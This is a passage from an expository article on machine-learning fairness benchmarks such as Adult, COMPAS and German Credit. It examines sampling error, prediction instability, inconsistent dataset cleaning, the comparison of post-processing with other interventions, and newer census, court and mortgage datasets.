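| COMPAS, race | False positive rate | 498 and 625 | 30% and 20% | ±5 points |
| Adult, sex | True positive rate | 531 and 2,975 | 50% and 60% | ±5 points |

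The COMPAS row uses counts from *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, which lists 1,660 Black defendants and 2,083 others without a new arrest. (Its total matches the column for any later arrest, not the two-year label, but this hardly affects the margin.)

Some published improvements are much larger than these margins. Asiaee and Aryan's strict setting cut the gap on Adult from 18.5 to 2.9 points, which sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain. But on German Credit, Ceccon and colleagues measured a gap by age of only 7 points before they changed any labels. Even a method that removed this gap entirely would improve it by only half the margin.

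The margin somewhat overstates the problem when a paper compares two methods on the same test set, because an unusual draw of people affects both. But the comparison is still weak with 33 people. Suppose a new method approves all the good young borrowers the old one approved, plus some it refused. A sign test calculates how often coin tosses would give such a one-sided result. To reach the usual 5% threshold, the new method must approve at least six more borrowers than the old one, which raises the approval rate among the 33 by 18 percentage points.

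Many researchers average their results over several random splits. The average depends less on any one split, but every split draws on the same 110 good young borrowers. Even if each of them appeared in a test set exactly once, as in cross-validation, the margin of error for the gap would be about 8 points. To reduce the margin to 3 points with a single 30% test set, a researcher would need around 23,000 loans with the same mix of borrowers.

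### How often retrained models disagree

The interval above treats the model as fixed, but a model also depends on which people happen to be in its training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They split each dataset into training and test rows, then made 101 new training sets by bootstrapping, which means sampling the training rows at random with replacement. Each new set is as large as the original training set, but some people appear in it several times and others not at all. They trained one model on each set and used all 101 models to predict outcomes for the same test people. They repeated this for ten splits, or five on the largest datasets.

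Their main measure is self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples of the same data agree about a given person. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models predict a new arrest and $B_0$ predict none, it is

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

The fraction is the chance that two models picked at random disagree. If all 101 models agree, self-consistency is 1. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the person is about equally likely to get either prediction, depending on which model the researcher trained. At 0.7, roughly 82% of the models agree, which is more than the value might suggest. Self-consistency doesn't measure accuracy, so it can be 1 even when all 101 models are wrong.

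With random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, about half of the people in COMPAS had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. The pattern was almost identical for white and non-white defendants. On Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less stable for men than for women, probably because so few women have high incomes that the models consistently predict "low" for them.

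These figures depend strongly on the type of model. The next table gives the share of people with a self-consistency below 0.75, meaning at least 15 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Each range covers the two groups compared, which are defined by race for COMPAS and mostly by sex for the other datasets.

| | Rows | Logistic regression | Random forests | Single decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
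| COMPAS | 6,167 | 22–23% | 54% | 62–64% |
| Adult | 30,162 | 2–4% | 11–28% | 18–38% |
| Credit Card Default | 30,000 | 2–3% | 24–28% | 57–60% |
| Newer census incomes, California | 195,665 | 1% | 32–35% | 49–51% |

Cooper and colleagues suggest that small datasets may be to blame, and the logistic regression results in the table are consistent with this. But decision trees gave conflicting predictions for half of the people in the California data, which has over 30 times as many rows as COMPAS, so more data doesn't make every kind of model stable. The random forests on COMPAS also badly overfitted, with about 95% accuracy on the training rows but only 63% on the test rows, compared with just over 70% and 67% for logistic regression. A careful researcher would therefore have had reason to reject the models with the most striking instability. Even so, logistic regression gave unstable predictions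 for more than a fifth of defendants.

### Voting and abstaining

Cooper and colleagues then combined the 101 models into a single classifier by majority vote. The "simple" version outputs the majority prediction if self-consistency is at least 0.75 and otherwise abstains. In the "super" version, each of the 101 votes is itself the majority vote of a smaller group of models (51 for COMPAS). These votes are more stable than those of single models, so fewer people fall below the threshold. With random forests on COMPAS, the simple version abstained for 54% of people and the super version for 11%.

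Abstaining removes the hardest cases. On Adult, the simple version with random forests was wrong about 8% of the people it classified, compared with 17% for a single forest. The error rate among the people it declined to classify was close to 40%, and somebody still has to decide those cases. Abstention can also affect groups unevenly, since this version abstained for 28% of men and 11% of women.

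With logistic regression on COMPAS, the researchers report that false positive rates for non-white and white defendants differ by 2.1 percentage points for single models, 3.0 for simple voting and 1.8 for super voting. They found similarly small differences on most of their other tasks, including two large sets of mortgage applications. The exceptions they name are Adult and a newer census task about employment, both with groups defined by sex. They conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness intervention, and that many interventions are therefore unnecessary in practice.

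### Why the reported gaps are so small

The paper defines the false positive rate in the usual way, as a share of the people with a negative label, but its tables don't follow that definition. For non-white defendants, for example, the tables list a false positive rate of 14.7%, a false negative rate of 18.3% and a total error of 33.0%. The two rates add up to the total error throughout the tables, apart from rounding, as they would if both were shares of the whole group.

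The usual rates can be recovered from the same tables. Single models flagged 45.3% of non-white defendants. Since 14.7% were flagged wrongly, 30.6% were flagged correctly, and adding the 18.3% whom the models missed gives a base rate of 48.9%. The false positive rate is then

$$\frac{14.7}{100-48.9} = 28.8\%$$

The same calculation gives 20.6% for white defendants, so the gap is about 8 points instead of 2. The table below shows the same comparison for both kinds of voting and for random forests on Adult.

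| Gap in percentage points | Single models | Simple voting | Super voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positives as a share of the whole group | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| COMPAS, usual false positive rate | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| COMPAS, true positive rate | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Adult, missed high earners as a share of the whole group | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Adult, true positive rate | 10 | 17 | 10 |

On Adult, the direction of the gap depends on the denominator. By the usual definition, which counts only people who had high incomes, single forests missed 37% of the men and 47% of the women. As a share of all men and all women, the missed high earners were 11.6% of men and 5.3% of women, because far more of the men had high incomes. Simple voting widens the gap from 10 points to 17 by the usual definition, among the people it classifies, but narrows it from 6.3 points to 4.1 when the denominator is all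 men or all women.

The California income data show the same thing. Logistic regression wrongly classified 11.6% of all non-white people and 11.6% of all white people as low earners, so the reported gap was zero. But a smaller share of non-white people had high incomes, so the model missed 32% of non-white high earners and 26% of white ones. Unstable predictions can't explain that difference, because the dataset has nearly 200,000 rows and the models agreed on 99% of the people.

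On German Credit, the small gaps have other causes. Cooper and colleagues used the corrected release and dropped the 310 borrowers whose sex is unclear, which left 92 women in the data and about 18 to 28 in each test set. Logistic regression's error rate for women averaged 23.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points across the ten splits, so a real difference of several points between women and men could easily go unnoticed. Simple voting with random forests approved 99.9% of the women and 98% of the men it classified, so its predictions were nearly constant.

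### Comparing the result with ProPublica's audit

ProPublica's false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. This gap is much larger than the 1.8 to 3 points in Cooper and colleagues, and much of the difference arises because ProPublica divided by the defendants with no new arrest within two years, rather than by the whole group. Those defendants made up 49% of Black and 61% of white defendants in ProPublica's file, so false positives were 22% and 14% of the whole groups, a gap of about 8 points.

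A real difference remains between ProPublica's 22 points and the 8 points that single logistic regressions give by the usual definition. The groups differ, because Cooper and colleagues combine Black, Hispanic, Asian and other defendants as "non-white". The models also differ. ProPublica audited Northpointe's commercial score, counting medium and high as positive, whereas the newer study trained its own models without race as an input and flagged anyone with an estimated risk of at least 50%. Abstention can't explain the 8 points, since single models classify everyone, but it does affect the voting results, which cover only the people who were classified. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each difference contributes. In any case, a small gap in a retrained model isn't evidence that the commercial score was fair.

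### A gap measured on one model

The study's warning about single models holds whichever denominator is used. Among 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS, one misclassified 40.5% of non-white defendants and 31.5% of white defendants, while another misclassified 35.2% and 42.2%. Their overall error rates were almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.6%. A researcher who trained only one of these two models would report a disadvantage for non-white or white defendants depending on which one it was.

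These are the extremes of a large collection, so most researchers would get less extreme results. The extremes also tend to come from the same splits. The three forests with the largest excess error for white defendants all used one split, and the three with the largest excess of false positives for non-white defendants all used another. This suggests that much of the variation comes from which defendants are in the test set, which retraining on the same split wouldn't reveal.

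An intervention can look effective only because the researcher started from an unusually unfair model. If a model's gap between groups is large by chance, applying a method and retraining will probably shrink the gap even if the method does nothing. Nobody knows how often this has happened in published work. Cooper and colleagues tried to reproduce the experiments in many well-cited theoretical papers, but the code was almost always unavailable. New work is easier to check, because their voting methods take about an hour or less on COMPAS or German Credit. Researchers could train both the ordinary model and the corrected one many times, on many splits, and report how the difference between them varies.

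### Has accuracy reached its limit?

Fairness papers also compare how much accuracy each method loses, which requires a dataset on which better methods score higher. A benchmark is saturated when it leaves so little room for improvement that better methods no longer score higher. The term usually refers to tests on which models score near 100%, but accuracy can also stop improving at a much lower level because the columns contain too little information about the outcome.

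Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear model with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, Northpointe's commercial risk score. The inputs were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* adds that the small model almost matched COMPAS in bias as well as accuracy. So a model can have nearly the same gap between groups without using the answers to Northpointe's questionnaire.

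Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to predict, from short descriptions, whether real defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person judged 50 defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reports that they were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The logistic regressions in Cooper and colleagues reached 67% with 404 input columns, after converting categories to yes-or-no columns. The hundreds of extra columns add very little accuracy here, and they probably make the predictions less stable, because a model with more inputs can more easily fit chance patterns in its training data.

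Accuracy on Adult has barely changed either, from 85.9% in Kohavi and Becker's 1996 notes to 85.4% for Asiaee and Aryan's AdaBoost in 2026. The table compares the possible gain in accuracy over a constant prediction with the sampling error of accuracy on a 30% test set. The German Credit row covers the 690 borrowers Cooper and colleagues kept.

| | Constant prediction | Fitted models | Room | Margin |
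|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76% | 85–86% | 9–10 points | ±0.6 points |
| COMPAS | 55% | 61–67% | 6–12 points | ±2 points |
| German Credit | 72% | 68–76% | 4 points at most | ±6 points |

Adult is large enough to detect the loss of a point or two of accuracy that a fairness intervention might cause, but it is much less useful for showing that one good method beats another by a few tenths of a point. On German Credit, the margin of error is larger than the best model's entire advantage in accuracy over approving everyone. Random forests were no more accurate than approving everyone, and single decision trees were less accurate. A paper that reports a fairness gain on German Credit "without significant loss of accuracy" may have started with a model that was barely more accurate than approving everyone.

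A limit on accuracy also restricts how fair a model can be. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* proves this for scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that among people given a 30% risk, for example, 30% turn out positive. The proof uses two kinds of unfairness. Imbalance is the difference between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between groups in actual outcomes among people with the same score. With suitable weights, and with unfairness in opposite directions cancelling out, the two add up to

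$$\text{mean squared error} \times \big(P(\text{group} \mid Y=1) - P(\text{group} \mid Y=0)\big)$$

In the COMPAS counts above, Black defendants make up 58.7% of the people with a new arrest and 44.3% of those without one. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone the base rate. Multiplying the difference between the two shares by the model's error gives about 0.03. If each score means the same risk for both groups, all of this has to appear as imbalance. After dividing by the weights, Black defendants would receive risk estimates about 12 points higher, on average, than other defendants with the same outcome.

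No method has made predictions on COMPAS much more accurate, so researchers can't reduce this total much either. An intervention that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can reduce one kind of unfairness only by increasing the other, and one that increases the error increases the total. In the experiments that accompany the proof, many of the interventions mostly traded one kind for the other. A paper that measures only equalized odds on COMPAS can therefore report a large improvement even though the same score now corresponds to different risks in different groups.

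## Would a different dataset or different cleaning change which method looks best?

A different dataset or different cleaning would often change which method looks best, at least on fairness measures. When Simson and colleagues prepared one dataset in the ways that published papers had, the fairest model in one version was usually unremarkable in another. Across 44 datasets, no fairness intervention consistently performed best. However, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compared 11,000 models and found that no method beat one of the oldest and simplest. Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies compare methods.

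### One name, many tables

Papers that name the same dataset often use different tables:

| | Adult rows | COMPAS rows |
|---|---|---|
| Asiaee and Aryan, February 2026 | 48,842 | 5,278 |
| *Where to Intervene?*, July 2026 | 47,621 | 5,050 |
| Simson and colleagues, October 2025 | 32,560 | 6,172 |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2023 | 30,162 | 6,167 |

Adult comes as a training file of 32,561 rows and a test file of 16,281. Cooper and colleagues' count matches the training file without its 2,399 incomplete rows. Simson and colleagues' count is one short of the full training file, perhaps because their software read the first person as a row of column names. (Their copy of Communities and Crime is also one row short.)

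The row count in *Where to Intervene?* looks like a mistake. The paper reports deleting every row with a missing value, which should leave 45,222 rows, but its dataset has 2,399 more. The training file has exactly 2,399 incomplete rows, so the deletion probably worked only on the test file. The likely cause is that Adult marks missing values with question marks.

Papers also choose and code the columns differently. *Where to Intervene?* drops capital gains and capital losses from Adult, groups ages into five-year bands and replaces countries with continents. On COMPAS it keeps only six inputs, but one of them is Northpointe's own risk category, so its models indirectly use questionnaire answers that aren't in the file. It keeps only Black and white defendants, as Asiaee and Aryan do, but ends up with 228 fewer people than they do, and the cleaning steps it lists don't obviously explain the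 difference.

Readers often can't tell which version of a dataset a paper used. For a 2024 study of data practices, Simson and colleagues read the papers, supplements and any code for 262 prediction experiments. In 98 of them they couldn't tell which columns the model had used, and in another 34 they had to guess, so half didn't document their inputs properly. They couldn't reconstruct the label in 41 experiments or the protected attribute in 23. Even after searching the web, they found code for only 39% of the experiments. The choices that papers did describe varied. Among the COMPAS papers, for example, they counted eight ways of handling race.

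### Seven versions of Bank Marketing

Simson and colleagues then measured how such choices affect a comparison of models. Nine papers in their survey used Bank Marketing, the records of a Portuguese bank's sales calls. They differed in which of two files they used, which protected attribute they chose (age, marital status or job), and where they divided clients by age. Among them, the nine used seven different combinations of these choices.

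The researchers trained the same 13 models on each of the seven versions. Twelve were models that an automated machine learning package offers by default, and the other was a logistic regression. They averaged the results over ten random splits and ranked the models twice, once by F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and the true positive rate, and once by what they call the equalized odds difference. Their formula for that difference compares only true positive rates, so it gives the equal opportunity gap.

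To compare the rankings from two versions, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation equals 1 when both versions put the models in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means the two orders are almost unrelated. Across the seven versions, the average was 0.747 for the F1 score and 0.04 for the fairness measure.

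Suppose someone picks the top model of the 13 on one version and then moves to another. If the ranks are related roughly linearly, the model's expected rank there is $7 - 6\rho$. The model with the best F1 score would rank second or third on average, while the fairest model would rank about seventh, the same as a random pick. In one run, the second-fairest model on one version was the second least fair on another. The choice of model matters because the fairest and least fair models on the same version differed by 10 percentage points on average.

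The figure of 0.04 probably overstates the effect of cleaning alone. Some of the seven versions have different protected attributes, and there is little reason to expect the model that is fairest by age to be fairest by marital status. Sampling error must also play a part. When papers compare clients aged 25 to 60 with everyone else, the smaller group has only about 2,000 people in the whole file, and the true positive rate uses only those who said yes. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable, which Simson and colleagues attribute to its use of everyone in the test set.

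They also repeated the experiment with a set of mostly fairness-aware algorithms from an earlier comparison, ranking them by accuracy and by the ratio of the two groups' positive prediction rates. The fairness rankings were again unstable, so the problem extends beyond ordinary models to those designed to be fair.

### Seven interventions on 44 datasets

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson and colleagues varied the dataset instead, testing seven fairness interventions on FairGround, their collection of 44 tabular datasets. Two of the interventions change the data, four change the training and one adjusts the predictions. They used each dataset with several protected attributes or pairs of attributes, which made 136 scenarios. They ran the seven interventions, and a plain logistic regression for comparison, on five random splits of each scenario, producing 5,440 models.

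A large share of the interventions' effects on performance and fairness, compared with the logistic regression, were 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger improvements in fairness often came with a loss of performance. Three methods tended to rank well: learning fair representations, grid search (a relative of exponentiated gradient) and adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second one trained to predict the protected attribute. But their rankings varied a lot between scenarios, and no method was consistently best. Learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

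The researchers then tried to predict how well each method would work from statistics about the dataset. One property, how well the other columns predict the protected attribute, mattered for all seven methods. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' experiment, in which artificial label bias did far more damage on Adult, whose columns reveal sex, than on COMPAS. The difference between the groups' base rates was important for some methods and negligible for others. The method that looks best on Adult could therefore do worse than another on a dataset whose columns reveal less about the protected attribute.

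On the usual three datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven interventions never had the smallest gap on either fairness measure, but each had the smallest equal opportunity gap at least once in the full collection. This is limited evidence that the usual datasets hide these methods' strengths, because a method that is no better than the others will still occasionally come first if it is tested in enough scenarios. The 44 datasets also include many versions of the same data, so the 136 scenarios are far from independent. Simson and colleagues call the results illustrative.

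### One survey, fifty states

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so a change in the ranking of methods between Adult and COMPAS is hard to explain. Ding and colleagues held nearly everything constant except the population. They trained boosted decision trees separately for each American state on their newer census data, with the same survey, columns and $50,000 cutoff. They then applied the same three interventions as in their Adult experiment, this time to reach demographic parity between Black and white people.

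Learning fair representations reduced the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Post-processing reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A paper that used data from one state could report either accuracy loss, depending on the state.

Ding and colleagues also compared one national model with separate models for each state, adding up the results for the whole country:

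| | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learning fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Post-processing | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | 0.6 points |

Intervening nationally rather than state by state also changes the numbers, but not the ranking of these two methods. Post-processing was more accurate both times and removed nearly the whole gap, while the other method lost 3 points of accuracy and narrowed the gap by 1 to 3 points. Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat adjusted thresholds on any of their datasets.

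### The case for a single winner

Cruz and Hardt tested that idea for equalized odds. (Moritz Hardt co-wrote both papers and helped invent the post-processing method in 2016.) Their version of post-processing chooses each group's threshold to make as few errors as possible while keeping the equalized odds difference between any two groups within a set limit.

They argue that earlier papers compared post-processing with its rivals on unequal terms. Popular software only offers post-processing that removes the gap between groups completely, which can require making some decisions at random. Rival methods usually leave a small gap, which lets them keep more accuracy. Rivals may also start from a better model.

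In an invented example, a new method built on boosted trees reaches 80% accuracy with a gap of 5 points, while a post-processed logistic regression reaches 76% with no gap. The new method appears to improve accuracy by 4 points. But the logistic regression reaches 77% when allowed a 5-point gap, and boosted trees post-processed to the same gap reach 80%, matching the new method.

To compare all models on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt use a step they call unprocessing. They take the scores from a model trained to be fair and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring the gap between groups. The result is roughly the model that training without the fairness constraint would have produced. The step changes an ordinary model very little. If scores match actual risk in every group, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors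 in each group.

They combined four types of model with five interventions where compatible, which gave 20 algorithms including the plain models. They trained each algorithm with 50 random settings, so each scenario had 1,000 models. Ten of the 11 scenarios came from five prediction tasks in Ding and colleagues' census data, each run first with four racial groups and then with two. The other came from the US survey of medical spending. In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate on a validation set, and post-processed that one model to every size of gap.

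In all 11 scenarios, the post-processed model matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error, at every size of gap. However, in three of the five census tasks with four groups, the model with the most accurate scores was trained with a fairness intervention. The interventions helped there by producing better scores, perhaps because some of them use much more computing time. Exponentiated gradient, for example, takes about ten times as long to train as plain boosted trees.

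An older theorem makes the result less surprising. If a model's scores are about as good as the available columns allow, choosing a threshold for each group is close to the best that any method can do, because the scores already contain the columns' information about the outcome. When the scores are worse than that, there are counterexamples in which another method does better. Cruz and Hardt think boosted trees come close enough to the best possible scores on large tables, and they found no counterexample in their data.

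The evidence covers a narrow set of datasets. Five of the six come from a single census survey and have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because of their faults. The sixth dataset, which has medical data on 49,075 people, gave wide margins of error, and they warn that scores on smaller datasets may be further from the ideal. When only Black and white people were included, two of the census tasks had gaps below 1 point before any intervention, which left little to correct. On the income task, the starting gap was 38 points with four racial groups and 16 with two.

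*Where to Intervene?* adds some evidence from Adult and COMPAS in an unusual setting, where models learn from artificial records and then make predictions about real people. The records are generated with differential privacy to protect the people in the original data. The paper scores each method on a combination of performance and the gap between groups. In 72.8% of comparisons, the better of two post-processing methods beat the best method that changes the data, and in 79.2% it beat the best method that changes the training. The comparisons excluded a third post-processing method whose results were less consistent, and this somewhat favors post-processing. Taken together, the interventions narrowed the gap in true positive rates in 73% of comparisons, but the gap in accuracy in only 40%.

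### Where the disagreement comes from

| | Simson and colleagues (2025) | Cruz and Hardt |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 44, many of them related | 6, from two surveys |
| Smallest dataset | 118 rows | 49,075 rows |
| Model that post-processing adjusts | Logistic regression | The most accurate of 1,000 |
| Settings tried for each method | One | 50 |
| Basis of comparison | Separate rankings for fairness and performance | Accuracy at the same gap |

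The last row probably matters most. Simson and colleagues take each method at whatever balance of fairness and performance it produces, then rank the methods on each measure separately. A method can rank first on fairness while losing a lot of accuracy, as learning fair representations often does. Cruz and Hardt ask which method is most accurate at a given fairness gap. Post-processing could be the most accurate at every gap and still rank first on neither measure, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

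The underlying models also differ. Simson and colleagues applied post-processing to a logistic regression. In Cruz and Hardt's main results, no model built on logistic regression came near the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. Post-processing can't add information that the scores lack, so starting from logistic regression put it at a disadvantage in the larger collection.

It isn't clear that both studies tested the same method. The text of *Bias Begins with Data* describes group-specific thresholds, but one of its tables lists "CalibratedEqOdds", a variant that also tries to keep a given score meaning the same risk in every group. That variant was the inconsistent third method in *Where to Intervene?*. If Simson and colleagues used it, we can learn little from their results about ordinary thresholds.

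Neither study isolates the effect of the datasets themselves, because neither compares methods at equal gaps on small tables. There is good reason to doubt that the census result carries over to German Credit. With the same split of the data, the validation set would contain only about 22 young borrowers who repaid on time, and a threshold chosen on so few people may not suit others. Models on German Credit also barely improve on approving everyone, so we cannot assume that their scores are close to the best possible. On a table that small, which method performs best could easily depend on the random split.

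On large census tables, the choice of method seems to matter less than the quality of the scores. A paper that reports beating post-processing on Adult needs to show that both methods started from equally good models and left the same gap between groups. Post-processing uses each person's group at the moment of decision, a practical drawback that no benchmark reveals. A lender that isn't allowed to consider sex or race when approving a loan can't use it and has to choose another method, even if the alternatives lose more accuracy.

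## Should researchers stop using these datasets, and what can replace them?

For most purposes, researchers can now do better than Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, though no single replacement serves every purpose. In 2024, Legast and colleagues described an "emerging consensus" that researchers should avoid these three datasets as benchmarks unless they can justify the choice. Critics disagree about what to do instead. Bao and colleagues object to any use of court data as a generic test of algorithms, while Ding and colleagues want to keep testing methods on tabular data about people, using better datasets.

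### The case against court data as a generic test

Bao and colleagues tell researchers not to use COMPAS or similar data to illustrate or compare fairness methods. They would object even if the labels were accurate, because a prediction is several steps away from what happens to a defendant. Judges can ignore a risk score, and many do. Local officials decide which scores count as high, and the chance of rearrest for a "high-risk" person has ranged from 10% to 42% across risk tools. Under the guidelines for one of these tools, the Public Safety Assessment, it should never recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, adopted it and recommended detention for people with the highest score. A method that halves the gap between groups in predictions may therefore leave the gap in detention unchanged.

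The choice of target is also political. Designing a system to minimize crime favours locking people up over rehabilitating them, and a researcher who copies the task from an earlier paper adopts that aim without discussing it. Bao and colleagues worry that readers will mistake a benchmark result for advice about criminal justice, but they give no example of a result that changed a policy.

If a paper uses COMPAS to reach a result about courts, it needs the context that Bao and colleagues ask for. If it only uses COMPAS as a convenient table for testing a new algorithm, a table about something less charged would do just as well. Bao and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask for a well-designed simulation in such cases. They still encourage computer scientists to work on criminal justice, together with criminologists and on specific questions.

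This objection is convincing for COMPAS but much weaker for Adult, since few people would take a prediction of 1994 incomes as policy advice. The case against Adult depends on its faults, above all the $50,000 cutoff.

### The case for keeping them

Few researchers have defended the old datasets at length. Most give their reasons in passing. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, for example, recommended Adult and COMPAS for comparison with earlier work. Fabris and colleagues come closest to weighing the datasets' merits. They note the general advantages of familiar data about real people, and they credit German Credit with capturing a real lending problem and COMPAS with having a realistic target and drawing attention to algorithmic fairness. But they advise scepticism about any broad claim of real-world significance based on these datasets.

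The usual argument for keeping these datasets, that they make results comparable across papers, is weaker than it looks. Papers use different rows and columns under the same dataset name, so readers often can't compare their results. Researchers who want a fair comparison have to rerun the rival methods, and they can do that on any dataset.

The old datasets also take little computing power to use. A student can download COMPAS and train hundreds of simple models on a laptop. However, a small sample from a large new dataset takes about as little.

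A better argument for keeping the old datasets is that critics have had time to find their faults. It took 25 years for anyone to publish Adult's exact source, 25 years for anyone to correct the German Credit code table, and three years for anyone to discover the missing cutoff in COMPAS. Newer datasets have had less scrutiny and may contain similar mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

Adult is also useful as a first check because researchers know it well. Good models classify about 85% or 86% of its people correctly, so a researcher who gets 95% knows that something is wrong with the code. Researchers can run this check before the real experiments and don't need to include it in the results.

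### The census tasks

Ding and colleagues built their successors to Adult from the American Community Survey, a compulsory questionnaire that the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Their free software package, folktables, downloads the data and prepares five prediction tasks. Each task has 255 versions, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. The table describes the national data for 2018.

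| Task: predict whether a person | People included | Rows | Constant prediction | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an income above $50,000 | Over 16, in work, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Lives at the same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
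| Has a job | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commutes for more than 20 minutes | Over 16, in work | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

These tasks avoid several of Adult's faults. The source is clear, the data are much newer, and even a single state can provide data on thousands of people. Researchers can also choose another income cutoff or define their own task. Because the survey records answers from everyone in the sample, the labels don't depend on an earlier decision by a bank or a judge.

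Ding and colleagues kept the $50,000 cutoff so that the income task could replace Adult. The cutoff is less extreme than it was in 1994, and a good model now beats the constant prediction by about 17 percentage points, compared with 9 or 10 on Adult. On the address task, boosted trees beat the constant prediction by only 2 points and logistic regression by 0.1, so the task would be a poor choice for measuring how much a fairness intervention reduces accuracy.

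The tasks remain as contrived as Adult's. Ding and colleagues chose 20 minutes as the cutoff for the commuting task because it was the national median. They limited the address task to young adults because more than 90% of the general population had kept the same address, which would have made the labels too imbalanced. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they don't correspond to any real decision.

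The artificial purpose of these tasks helps avoid the objection to COMPAS, because nobody is likely to read a result about commuting as advice to a court. Ding and colleagues say they offer the tasks for studying algorithms, not inequality itself.

Two other limits matter more. All the data are American, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, and all five tasks come from one survey, so doing well on all of them is weaker evidence for a method than doing well on five unrelated datasets. Because the labels are clean, researchers also can't use the tasks to test how a method handles selective labels unless they deliberately hide some of the labels.

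### Three large datasets about decisions

Lending and criminal justice need other sources. The main candidates are much larger than German Credit and COMPAS.

| | Wisconsin court records | US mortgage records | Bank Account Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row is | A criminal case | A mortgage application | An artificial application for a bank account |
| Rows | 1,476,967 | Millions a year | Six files of 1 million |
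| Period | 2000–2018 | New data every year | Eight months |
| Label | New offence within two years | The lender's decision | Fraud |
| Protected attributes available | Race, sex, age | Race, ethnicity, sex | Age, income, employment status |

**Wisconsin court records.** For *WCLD*, Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) paid $12,500 for a year's electronic access to records and assembled cases from all 72 of the state's county courts. The dataset has about 200 times as many rows as ProPublica's file, so it fixes that file's most obvious weakness, its small size. It includes 63,862 cases with Native American defendants and 13,540 with Asian defendants, whereas the usual COMPAS table has 11 and 31 people in these groups. Ash and colleagues removed names and dates of birth. They left out cases that ended after 2018 because their records stopped in 2020 and they needed two years to observe a new offence.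 ProPublica failed to apply such a cutoff to recidivists.

Ash and colleagues trained boosted trees and found that the model wrongly flagged 33% of Native American defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 25% of Black, 22% of white and 20% of Hispanic defendants. The largest gap is between Native American and Hispanic defendants, two groups that most COMPAS papers discard.

More data did not make reoffending easier to predict. The boosted trees were right 65.9% of the time, while always predicting no new offence would be right about 57.8% of the time. That gain of 8 percentage points is smaller than the gain of about 12 that logistic regression achieves on ProPublica's file.

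The label still has serious problems. Ash and colleagues lack jail records for the defendants, so they don't know how long each one was free to reoffend. They treat the outcome as missing when the sentence was longer than 180 days, which affects 12.9% of cases with Black defendants and 6.7% of those with white defendants. Among the remaining cases, the reoffending rate is 46.4% for Black defendants and 40.3% for white defendants, a difference of 6 points. Depending on the missing outcomes, the difference across all cases could be anywhere from −4 to 16 points.

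The data share other weaknesses with COMPAS. They miss crimes committed outside Wisconsin, and Ash and colleagues warn that convictions don't accurately reflect who commits crimes. The agency that filed each case recorded the defendant's race. For about 5% of defendants, different cases listed both white and another race, and Ash and colleagues used the other race when they measured gaps. To label violent reoffending, they had GPT-4 classify about 45,000 charge descriptions. They couldn't measure the accuracy of these classifications, and GPT-4 sometimes gave different answers for the same description.

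Each row is a case, so one person can appear several times. If a researcher splits the rows at random, the same person may end up in both the training and test sets. The dataset includes an identifier for each defendant, so researchers can keep all of a person's cases in the same set.

Ash and colleagues hope that researchers will use the Wisconsin records to compare fairness algorithms, among other things. Bao and colleagues' objection to using the Florida data this way applies equally to the Wisconsin records. These records are more useful for studying courts, since they also cover judges, counties and sentences.

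**Mortgage records.** The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most American mortgage lenders to report the applications they receive, and the government publishes the records. Ash and colleagues note that the researchers who measured self-consistency on COMPAS concluded that small datasets can muddle the evidence about fairness interventions, so they released a toolkit to make the mortgage data easier to use.

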